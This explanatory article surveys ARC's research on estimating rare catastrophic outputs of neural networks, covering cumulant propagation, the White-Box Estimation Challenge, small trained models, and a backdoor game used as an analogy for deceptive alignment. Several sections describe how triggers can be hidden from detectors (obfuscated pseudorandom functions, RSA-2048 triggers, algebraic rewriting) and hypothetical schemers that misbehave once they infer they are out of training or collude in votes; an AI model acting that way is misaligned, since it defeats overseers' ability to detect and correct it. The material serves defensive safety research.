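Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, extends the rule to every part of a network and to anything calculated from it. For example, if two neurons fire together on 100 samples, the estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general. One of Winer's examples is to estimate the average of λ, the +1 or −1 function from the Riemann hypothesis example, over the first 2³⁰ whole numbers. Suppose you check 1,000 of them and the values add up to +40. A sampler divides by 1,000 and gets 0.04. If you presume that the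 values are unrelated, you can't use the ones you checked to predict the others, so you divide by 2³⁰ and get about 0.00000004. The second estimate is much better, because the true average should be roughly 0.00003 or less in size.

Winer adds that you may choose which numbers to check at random, as long as you don't assume that the rest resemble them. So a mechanistic estimator can use randomness, although Neyman offers its absence as a rough test. Hilton says that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most algorithms, with very few borderline cases. That may be enough to guide their work, but nobody else can prove or refute the principle as a whole until ARC can write down the definition.

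Researchers can test particular cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that a mechanistic method was more efficient than sampling on simple networks with random weights.

### An experiment with rare words

Before ARC formulated the principle, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods on small trained transformers with one to four layers. They drew each token of the input (a word or piece of a word) independently. In place of a catastrophe, they picked an arbitrary token, such as "tree", and estimated how often the model would score it above every other next token. The true probabilities, which they found using about a billion runs of the model, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about as much computation as 100,000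 runs. They scored the estimates with a measure suited to very small probabilities instead of squared error.

The best of the methods inspired by ARC's ideas, quadratic logit decomposition, works with the activations in the network's last hidden layer, which determine the score of every token. It has these steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations.
2. Split each set of activations into a part a, which lies in a direction chosen for the target token, and a remainder b.
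3. Combine every a with every b, and find the share of these n² combinations in which the target token wins.

If n is 100,000, there are 10 billion combinations, but a sorting trick removes the need to check them one by one. The method assumes a and b are independent, so a value of a seen with one input could just as well have occurred with another input's b.

The rival methods searched for inputs that produce the target token. They used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes the rare event more common, then corrects for this by giving each input x the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P is the real distribution. An input that is a thousand times more likely under Q than under P therefore counts for a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to choose which input tokens Q should favor.

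Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Quadratic logit decomposition came second, and it clearly beat both naive sampling and a method that fitted a normal distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the decomposition can bias the estimate because it guarantees that a and b are uncorrelated, but not that they are independent. Wentworth's leaky radio device, where the leak was the square of the signal, fails for the same reason.

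The experiment counts more against the method than against the principle, because the method analyzed only the last layer and used no advice about the rest of the network, but it isn't evidence in ARC's favor either. Hilton wants the strongest forms of the conjecture to cover importance sampling too, and acknowledges that ARC has not shown this for realistic transformers. Importance sampling could itself fail on a deceptive model, because it has to find bad inputs before it can count them, and a trigger based on a hash function could prevent that.

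### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who did theoretical research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very skeptical of the agenda and explained why in the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). His biggest worry is that good estimates may be impossible. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill you. A story could reach that ending in many unlikely ways, and Matolcsi can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

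ARC's usual reply was that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself knows. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what this meant and still couldn't explain it. If it means the probability a scheming model assigns to its own trigger occurring, extracting that number is the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

In 2026, someone who had recently returned to ARC gave a bolder answer in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, saying that ARC now expects to explain *everything* about a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to predict how much losing its queen lowers a chess model's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing out many games. Experiments can test this standard, unlike the vague one it replaces, but it doesn't make the ChatGPT problem look any easier.

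Matolcsi also doubts that developers could find the right distributions. They would have to describe a realistic kind of situation in which the model might misbehave, without being able to name a specific input. Christiano's old example of a hard trigger is the prime factors of RSA-2048. A model could behave well until it saw the factors, which it could check instantly. If developers filled in the factors at random, the chance of getting them right would be below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimator would therefore give a negligible risk, and training would get almost no signal. But somebody may factor the number one day, and the model would then see the factors and misbehave.

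Neyman accepts that D would have to include distributions that nobody can sample from. Hilton suggests describing them implicitly, for instance as "inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros", and hopes that an estimator could work from the description. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal. One ARC researcher replied that small estimates getting "lost in the noise" was among the objections that seemed most serious, though Christiano still thought ARC could resolve it.

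The estimates also have to stay accurate while developers train against them. Training can lower the estimate by making the model safer or, as Goodhart's law would predict, by exploiting the estimator's mistakes. Matolcsi still thinks much simpler estimators could improve on ordinary adversarial training, which needs examples of bad behavior.

### The detector and the real world

An accurate estimator wouldn't help if C gave the wrong labels. If M is smarter than C, it may find a catastrophic output that C considers harmless, and training would then favor that output. ARC hopes to make C good enough that M could fool it only by deliberately trying, and to catch those attempts with mechanistic anomaly detection. Let A(x) be 1 if C(M(x)) is 0 for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. Developers would then train M to minimize

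E_{x∼D}[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}],

so that an output counts as safe only if it looks safe for the usual reason. With anomaly detection mostly on hold, the plan for now assumes a detector that nobody knows how to build.

The other assumption is that we have a usable description of real inputs. Suppose a model turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property occurs in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Presuming independence, the probability that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². Matolcsi points out that the properties may well be correlated in real prompts. Whether they are depends on the people who write the prompts, so examining the model's weights might never reveal it.

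Winer agrees that developers have to measure some things, such as how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. Winer is willing to use samples here because nothing has optimized nature to look good to us or fool us, whereas gradient descent has optimized a model's weights to look good to us and possibly to fool us. For example, if the inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean, you could estimate the mean from T samples and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. The squared error shrinks like 1/T, as it does when you run the samples through the network, but it starts out smaller. The argument for sampling is less convincing when inputs come from attackers or other AI systems, because those inputs may have been optimized to cause trouble.

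If developers can learn facts from data, they also need a reason not to accept "this model always behaves well" as one of them. The 2026 commenter suggests preferring simple facts. Developers can take it as given that "Obama" follows "Barack" because that fact is simple enough. The claim that a model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so developers should look for simpler facts they could derive it from. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan and intends to return to it once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

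## How well the methods work on random and small trained networks

The simplest purely computational setting is an untrained network with random weights and random inputs. It has no learned structure to discover, and its inputs follow a known distribution, but the standard way to estimate its average output is still to run samples through it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, gives a more efficient method that uses no samples.

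An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network made of layers of n neurons each, where n is the width. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function φ to it. With L hidden layers, the output is

M_θ(x) = W_{L+1} φ(W_L … φ(W_2 φ(W_1 x)) …)

where each W is an n × n matrix of weights. The researchers drew every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. They then estimated the average of M_θ(x) over inputs made of n independent standard normal numbers. In most of their experiments φ was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The estimator receives the weights and has to answer for that particular network, so it can't rely on what random networks do on average.

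### Passing a distribution through the layers

The method, called cumulant propagation, estimates the distribution of values in each layer and uses it to estimate the distribution in the next, without following individual inputs.

It describes a distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For a single variable with mean μ, the third cumulant is E[(X − μ)³], which measures how lopsided the distribution is. All cumulants of a normal distribution above the second order are zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal.

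Take two neurons in the first layer whose weighted sums each have mean 0 and variance 1. If Z is a standard normal variable, then

E[ReLU(Z)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and E[ReLU(Z)²] = 1/2,

so each neuron's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. Suppose a neuron in the second layer takes the first output and subtracts half of the second. Its weighted sum has mean 0.399 − 0.199 ≈ 0.199. If the two outputs are uncorrelated, its variance is 0.341 + ¼ × 0.341 ≈ 0.426. The algorithm now treats this sum as normal and applies the formula for the average of ReLU over a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

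μ·P(Z < μ/σ) + σ·p(μ/σ),

where p is the standard normal density. The answer is about 0.372, and the algorithm repeats the process for the next layer.

A more careful version also tracks covariances. Suppose the two sums in the first layer have a covariance of 0.1. Each is positive half the time, so the covariance of the outputs is about ½ × ½ × 0.1 = 0.025 (the exact figure is 0.0258). Including this covariance lowers the variance in the second layer to 0.401 and the neuron's average output to 0.365.

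Some error remains because ReLU outputs are lopsided, so their sum isn't quite normal. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many of these outputs, and most of the lopsidedness averages out. Third and fourth cumulants account for part of what is left, but they take a lot of computation, since 256 neurons have about 17 million third-order cumulants. K is the highest order the researchers track.

The approximation for covariances works because two different neurons in a wide network are only weakly correlated. A neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so the algorithm has to handle variances separately. When the researchers removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

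### Two theorems and their conditions

To get a mean squared error of about ε² by sampling, you need about 1/ε² runs of the network, and each run takes about n² steps. Wu and colleagues proved two results, both up to constant factors:

- Cumulant propagation achieves a mean squared error of ε² in time n²/ε², the same as sampling.
- If ε² is O(1/n²), a version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes only n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

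For a network of width 1,000 and a target ε² of one in a million, sampling would take on the order of 10¹² steps and the compact version 10⁹. The first theorem also proves ARC's matching sampling principle in a case where the estimator needs no advice.

The theorems assume random weights, polynomial activation functions, and a fixed depth as the width grows. They bound the average error over random choices of weights, so they don't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but the researchers expect they can extend the proofs to it, and the method worked on ReLU networks in their experiments.

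The assumption about depth matters more. The researchers conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of a single output, is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. Their measurements at width 256 fit this. With two hidden layers, the compact versions had about a thousandth of sampling's error for the same amount of arithmetic. With four, the improvement was roughly 10 to 100 times, and the best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by more than 100 times. With eight, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method currently does less well in running time, because the code spends most of its time on minor steps that nobody has optimized.

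Neyman reported that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has an algorithm that competes with sampling, in theory and in practice, at estimating the size of an intersection of randomly chosen half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so this is like estimating how often a random input makes every neuron in a group fire. ARC extended the algorithm to permanents of random matrices and to the chance that random true-or-false values satisfy a random list of logical conditions. It later described fairly general methods for averages of random products, a form that includes several of these problems. Neyman also listed trained two-layer networks among the settings where ARC had made progress toward matching sampling.

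### Rare events and a student network

The experiment most relevant to safety estimates the probability of a rare event. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a rule that outputs 1 if a neuron's weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3. The third-order method used about as much arithmetic as running the network 5,695 times.

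With that many samples, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling once the true probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The third-order method's error was still under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every other method tested until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million. ARC's safety plan needs this kind of advantage, but the event was an easy one, since it only involved a single neuron exceeding a threshold in a network where each neuron's sum is nearly normal. The tail of the distribution is very different for a model that misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger.

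The estimates also have gradients, so developers can train a network to lower them. The researchers trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16 without running an input through either. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the method may be less efficient because their guarantees cover only random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. They note that in 2022 Fischer and colleagues had already trained small models on images of handwritten digits using only means and covariances.

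### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited other people to improve on its algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, but says the organizers are very confident that better ones exist.

Contestants submitted programs that estimate the average output of each neuron in a random ReLU network from the network's weights. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, scored each program by multiplying its mean squared error in the final layer by the share of the computing budget it used. Lower scores were better, but using less than a minimum share of the budget did not lower the score further. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best method not to use sampling.

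| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up (from May 2026) | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | none |
| Phase 1 (from June) | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 (until October 17) | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 |

The prize round used networks four times as deep as the warm-up's, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), and ARC's expectation proved wrong there. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. One team recounts in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that it entered with an estimator based on covariances and ended up with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

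*A technique census of Phase 1*, which a contestant compiled from the published write-ups with an LLM's help, reports that ARC's own third-order method had 46 times less error than the comparison method with four layers, but only 1.3 times less with 32 layers, where the gain was also unstable. A small error in the estimated means of one layer stays about the same size as it passes through later layers, so the errors from all 32 layers add up.

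The better samplers also used the weights. One team calculated which neurons would almost always be on or off, and used its samples on the rest. Two other teams independently replaced random inputs with the same fixed set of 66,048 directions, chosen so that certain averages over them are exact. This method passes Neyman's rough test for being "mechanistic" because it uses no random numbers, but it is hard to classify because it still runs selected inputs through the network and averages the outputs.

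The organizers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. If the error grows like (L/n)³, this change alone cuts it by a factor of 8³, or 512. Cumulant propagation then beat sampling by a wide margin. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo estimated the advantage at about 200 times from their own measurements. Together, the two phases support ARC's theory of when its method works, but they don't show that it beats sampling in general.

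504aldo, who competed alone, was 10th of 139 on the public leaderboard on September 10, with a mean squared error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ using about 25% of the budget. The leader, marius_binner, had an error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ using about 16%. AIcrowd planned to award the prizes after rerunning each team's chosen program on new networks, rather than by these standings. 504aldo didn't know how the leading programs worked, but concluded that they probably represented the cumulants in a quite different way.

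At this size, ARC's published third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo found ways to compress it, then noticed that an important part of the fourth-order cumulants was close to a fixed multiple of the covariances in each layer. Using that multiple in place of the full calculation roughly halved the error with almost no extra computation. The reason for the pattern is still unknown.

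504aldo found the multiples by fitting them to eight other random networks, and a later version adjusts them for each new one. Fitting them this way assumes that a new network resembles the old ones, which is safe when all the networks come from the same random source but not for a trained model that might be deceptive. Anthropic's LLM, Claude, wrote all of the code under 504aldo's direction. ARC had wanted to find out how much LLMs could do on problems like this, where a single number measures progress.

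### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Phase 2 networks have 16.8 million weights each. With trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) got stuck at 432 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, collects trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The models ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

These models read the list one number at a time. After each number x, the model updates its hidden neurons h by

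h ← ReLU(A·h + b·x),

and at the end it gives each position a score, C·h, and picks the highest. The smallest model has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It has 10 parameters, four in A, two in b and four in C.

ARC worked out a perfect version of the model by hand, with b = (1, −1), the rows of A equal to (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of C equal to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 1. After the 3, the hidden neurons are (3, 0). After the 1, they are ReLU(−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the model correctly picks the second position. In general, the second score minus the first is 2(x₀ − x₁), which is positive exactly when x₁ is smaller.

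The trained model does nearly the same thing. Its score difference is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive but take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of these regions, it is enough to check which coefficient is larger. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, and there the coefficients have to be almost equal. They agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The model therefore changes its answer along a line tilted very slightly away from x₀ = x₁, and it is wrong when an input falls between the two lines. Since the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the error rate is about

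1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000,

very close to the measured rate. It took only a handful of operations to get this estimate, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

Under surprise accounting, which counts the unexplained coincidences in an explanation in bits, the total is about 40:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and whether each entry of A is larger than 1 in size;
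- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions;
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

Almost no surprise remains after that. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model. Forty bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

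This was close to checking every case. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the approach soon becomes infeasible. The next model, with 32 parameters, finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers had to use approximate symmetries in its weights to reduce the number of checks. They roughly matched sampling for the same amount of computation. They think they more or less fully understand the model, though they are less sure of this. They also used what they learned to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

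The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. The researchers looked for neurons with a recognizable function, as most interpretability researchers would. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Others help calculate the maximum with one number left out. This is useful because the maximum changes only if the number left out was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The researchers designed a network with 22 hidden neurons that calculates all ten of these maximums and is 99% accurate.

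But the researchers couldn't show that the trained model works like their design. They had found simple connections for five of its neurons, and most of the other 11 are densely connected. They described the five only approximately and had no way to account for how the errors build up. They understood something about the model but couldn't use that understanding to produce a good estimate of the model's accuracy, which is what ARC means by an explanation.

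The Alignment Research Center said it would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate matched sampling on this model, and offered the problem as a public challenge. Since one estimate could be right by luck, the center proposed testing the method on many copies of the model with noise added to the weights. The researchers expect a solution to need both recognizable features and the case-checking that worked on the smaller models, in a form an algorithm can carry out.

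### The distance to a frontier model

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 400 million times as many as the trained model that ARC couldn't explain. But size may not be the main difficulty, since wider random networks are easier for cumulant propagation.

Depth is harder to compare because a language model uses each token it writes as input for the next. In a single pass, GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a depth-to-width ratio of 1 to 128, which is better for the method than the ratio in Phase 2. But over 10,000 tokens, a chain of dependent steps can pass through nearly a million layers. The theorems assume a fixed depth, and the researchers don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, even for random MLPs. Language models also use transformers, which pass information between tokens in ways that an MLP doesn't.

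In all these results, the inputs come from a known distribution, but developers have only examples of real prompts. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC until recently didn't know how to approach inputs known only through examples, and has now reduced the problem to a series of bounded technical questions.

The methods' largest gap is probably in handling trained networks. Assuming that the weights are unrelated gives excellent estimates for wide random networks, but training creates relationships among the weights, and the researchers couldn't find enough of these relationships even in a model with 432 parameters. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part that training selected plus a random part. They think finding the structured part will probably require the record of training that ARC's overall plan already calls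 for.

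## Whether explanations can be found when structure is hidden

An explanation can exist and still be too hard to find, so ARC's failure to explain a model with 432 weights doesn't show that the model has no explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon in the first place at less than 50-50. Cryptography gives the clearest reason to doubt this second claim.

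### Programs that nobody can read

An indistinguishability obfuscator is a program that takes a circuit and returns a scrambled circuit that gives the same output on every input. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

Suppose one circuit finds the second-largest of ten numbers by sorting the list, and another of the same size does it by keeping a running record of the top two. After an obfuscator scrambles both circuits, no efficient method can tell which algorithm each one used. Circuits and neural networks can express essentially the same functions, so the same is true of networks. An efficient method that could identify the algorithm in every possible network would also work on the scrambled ones, contradicting the obfuscator's guarantee. So if such obfuscators exist,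 no efficient method can identify the algorithm in every possible network from its finished weights.

The scrambled network still has a short explanation, consisting of the original circuit and the random numbers the obfuscator used. Anyone who has these can run the obfuscator again and check that it produces the same weights. But nobody can work out the explanation from the weights alone.

Quanta Magazine (2020) reports that many computer scientists thought this kind of obfuscation was too good to be true, and that researchers had broken the candidates put forward since 2013. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) then proved in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* that such obfuscation exists if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Less careful obfuscation has done badly. A later survey by Jain, Lin and Sahai describes a 2021 contest in which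 people broke all 97 obfuscated programs submitted. This is mildly encouraging for ARC, since networks trained by gradient descent aren't designed to withstand attack. But ARC needs a method that works automatically and on very large networks.

### A game about hidden triggers

With some further cryptography, an obfuscator can also hide what a network does on a particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this problem as a game about backdoors:

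1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and a function f from some class F of functions that output 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

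The defender sees the whole function, including its internal structure, but only has to judge one input. Deciding whether a model contains a backdoor at all would be harder. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cites a 2022 result by Goldwasser and others, who used digital signatures to plant a backdoor that no efficient examination of the model can detect.

The trigger has to be random for the defender to have any chance. An attacker who could choose the trigger would find two functions that almost always agree, pick an input where they differ as the trigger, and treat either function as the original.

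If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(ε·VC(F))),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

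The defender wins by training several new models on random samples of the suspect model's behavior and having them vote on the input in question. If most of them disagree with the suspect model, the defender flags the input. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each new model is trained on about 200,000 samples. There is nearly a one-in-five chance that any one model's samples include an input on which f and f* disagree, but a majority vote over many models makes this harmless. By the bound in the proof, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

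The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time. Defenders limited to polynomial time can use the same strategy for any class of functions that has an efficient learning algorithm. For some classes, they can also win without learning.

Decision trees are the best example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and gives its answer when it reaches a leaf. Suppose f has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random. About one input in a million reaches a given leaf at depth 20, so at most about 0.1% of inputs reach any leaf at that depth or deeper. Suppose also that f and f* disagree on the trigger, which reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*. They must then disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits checked along the two paths. These inputs make up at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If ε is 2^−40, then a + b is at least 40. Since a is almost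 always below 20, b is almost always above 20. The defender only needs to check the depth that the given input reaches, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call a defense like this mechanistic, because it relies on how the function reached its answer and not on what it does with other inputs. Such a defense isn't easy to extend. For a logical formula, a defender might check whether any gate receives a combination of inputs that would be very rare on random data. Consider a formula on 31 bits that agrees with "x₃₀ AND x₃₁" except when the first 30 bits are all 1 and the last is 0. Written the obvious way, it has a part that switches on only when the first 30 bits are all 1. This happens about once in a billion random inputs, so a defender would notice it. Thomas Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs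 at least an eighth of the time on random data. Ordinary algebra turns one version into the other, so hiding a trigger from a simple test doesn't require cryptography.

With cryptography, the attacker can beat every efficient defender. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key K, and uses an obfuscated version as f. After the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right output on every input except the trigger and no information about the output there. The backdoored f* is an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key and has the wrong output for the trigger hard-coded.

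The proof compares f and f* with a third program, which is the same as f* except that its stored output is correct. This third program computes the same function as f, so nobody can efficiently tell the two apart after obfuscation. It differs from f* in a single stored bit, which looks random in both programs to someone with only the punctured key. An efficient defender therefore does only negligibly better than guessing. This result assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation exists and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

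### How far the analogy goes

ARC studied the game because a deceptively aligned model resembles a backdoored one. The original function f corresponds to a really aligned model, f* to a deceptive model that behaves the same way on almost all inputs, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves because it infers that it is no longer in training. ARC also argues that ε would be small in practice, because if the deceptive model misbehaved on much more than a fraction 1/VC(F) of its inputs, the bad behavior would appear during training and be trained away.

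The analogy fails because a schemer's trigger is not random but depends on the schemer's own reasoning about whether it is in training. This undermines the voting defense in particular. If ordinary training produced one schemer, it might produce others for the same reasons, and the new models could then all vote to approve the betrayal. Other methods that favor more "normal" functions have a similar weakness, since planning toward a goal may be a simple and general strategy that such methods prefer.

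In another respect the game is too pessimistic, because nobody expects gradient descent to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. ARC still takes obfuscation seriously because trained networks are already very hard to understand.

### Recording structure as it forms

Obfuscation would not protect the attacker from a defender who had the key K. That defender could calculate the correct output at the trigger and see that f* gives a different one. ARC responds that developers are in a similar position, since they can watch all of training and don't have to start from the finished weights.

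Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, thinks watching training is necessary for an estimate to hold up against an adversary. Whenever the model learned a fact, that fact would also go into the estimator's advice. If the model later planned to do harm through a chemical effect unknown to humans, the risk estimate would reflect that effect. Winer calls it "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest.

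It is unclear what form the advice should take. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine its weights, so a short program already describes them. But that program has to repeat the full training run to produce the weights, so it is a poor guide to what they do. Winer guesses that the advice might add a series of longer programs that each take less time to run.

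The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle turns the hope into a claim about computing time. Let Train be any training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights θ. The claim is that there is an algorithm Explain that turns the same seed into advice π, with

Time(Explain) ≤ O(Time(Train)),

such that the mechanistic estimator G runs in the same time as sampling and satisfies

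E_{c,s}[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

This is the earlier condition on the estimator's error, now averaged over training runs as well as contexts. The explainer has the seed, so it can replay the whole training run.

If explaining a model takes as long as training it, the alignment tax is about 100%. Neyman, writing for the Alignment Research Center, calls this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, but it is a lot to ask of companies racing each other. The O in the time bound also allows any constant factor, so the claim could be true with a tax of 1,000%. And since the error bound is an average over seeds, it allows a badly wrong estimate on a rare training run.

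The estimator also has to accept some of the advice unchecked. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An explainer with access to the training process can record this in the advice, but there may be no short way to prove it. Neyman thinks this is acceptable because the claim is already that estimates will be accurate over the randomness of training.

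A commenter on *Returning to ARC* said the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP, which would mean, roughly, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano answered that the plan might well fail but is not really related to that question. If P equaled NP, people could efficiently find any short, checkable explanation, even for an obfuscated network. ARC hopes only to explain structure that a training process has found, and to do so with about as much computation as the training used.

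ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an earlier argument that it should be possible to find explanations. If a model's explanation is no larger than the model, a search could improve both together, since each small change to the model would need only a small change to the explanation. But explanations can be larger than the things they explain. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off, the rules take about 200 bits to describe, but explaining a regularity might require specifying a pattern of 250 cells. ARC responded that such a pattern causes a noticeable regularity only if it appears often enough when the simulation runs, so a search that used as much computation as the simulation should find it too. Under this revised argument, explaining a model should take no more computation than finding the model and running it. ARC described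 this step as the natural candidate for the main technical risk in its plan, but had no clear counterexample.

ARC has made progress on this step only in narrow cases. For two-layer networks where training changes only the second layer, Neyman believes an algorithm could learn the advice alongside gradient descent, although ARC hadn't finished the estimator that would use it. For the general case, Neyman suggests using a compressed description of the network as the advice, but is unsure whether an explainer would have time to find one.

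The comparison with the secret key may also be too hopeful. The attacker in the game builds f* from K, so a record of the attacker's work contains K. A record of gradient descent contains the data, the random seed and every change to the weights, but gradient descent works without a description of the algorithm it produces. Nobody has shown that the record makes the reasons for a network's behavior much easier to find.

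### Matolcsi on what needs explaining

Even a complete record of training doesn't determine which facts an explanation should account for. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubts that its estimates are possible, thinks the agenda is most likely to fail here.

An explanation has to take some learned facts as given, such as "Obama" following "Barack". But if it can also take the model's good behavior as given, it is useless for detecting a schemer. ARC later responded to this problem by preferring simple facts. In 2025, Matolcsi knew of no principle for separating the two kinds of fact.

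He also worried about how an explainer with limited capacity would divide it. ARC itself listed this problem, capacity allocation, among its open questions, because it would probably be too hard to explain every aspect of a model's behavior well. Suppose a model stores the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't link them. A good explanation of these facts would derive both from gravity. An explainer rewarded for finding such connections might use up its capacity rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and have none left to explain anything related to deception.

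Limiting the explainer to the model's own thinking might not help, because that thinking, like human psychology, may be full of facts whose causes the model doesn't know. ARC usually replied by appealing to what the model itself knows, but Matolcsi suspected that this treats the model too much like a person. ARC also considered having the explainer account for why ARC's proposed catastrophe detector so rarely goes off. This would direct effort to the parts of the model that matter for safety, but nobody had a plan for tracing the detector's output back to those parts.

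Another of Matolcsi's examples reintroduces goals into the theory. People explain why there is food in a shop by saying that competent employees are responsible for stocking the shelves, without knowing how the food got there. Explanations of an AI system that works among people and other AI systems will need similar steps. But "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" explains guarding the diamond and hacking the camera equally well. Somebody has to decide how much of an explanation can rest on an agent's goals, and Matolcsi never learned what ARC would decide.

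Having to start the explainer when training starts also creates practical difficulties. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting text, so ARC would need an explanation of the model's success at prediction that is general enough to adapt later to any behavior of interest. If a company was still fine-tuning a base model from years earlier, ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from scratch.

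Matolcsi put the chance of the ambitious agenda working at about 0%, while colleagues at ARC usually said 10–20%.

### The replies

One commenter argued that gradient descent already solves the allocation problem. A language model memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack" but works out a general rule for falling fruit, because that is what lowers the loss. Training explanations with a well-chosen loss might work the same way, so that an explanation would treat a fact as given only if the network does too.

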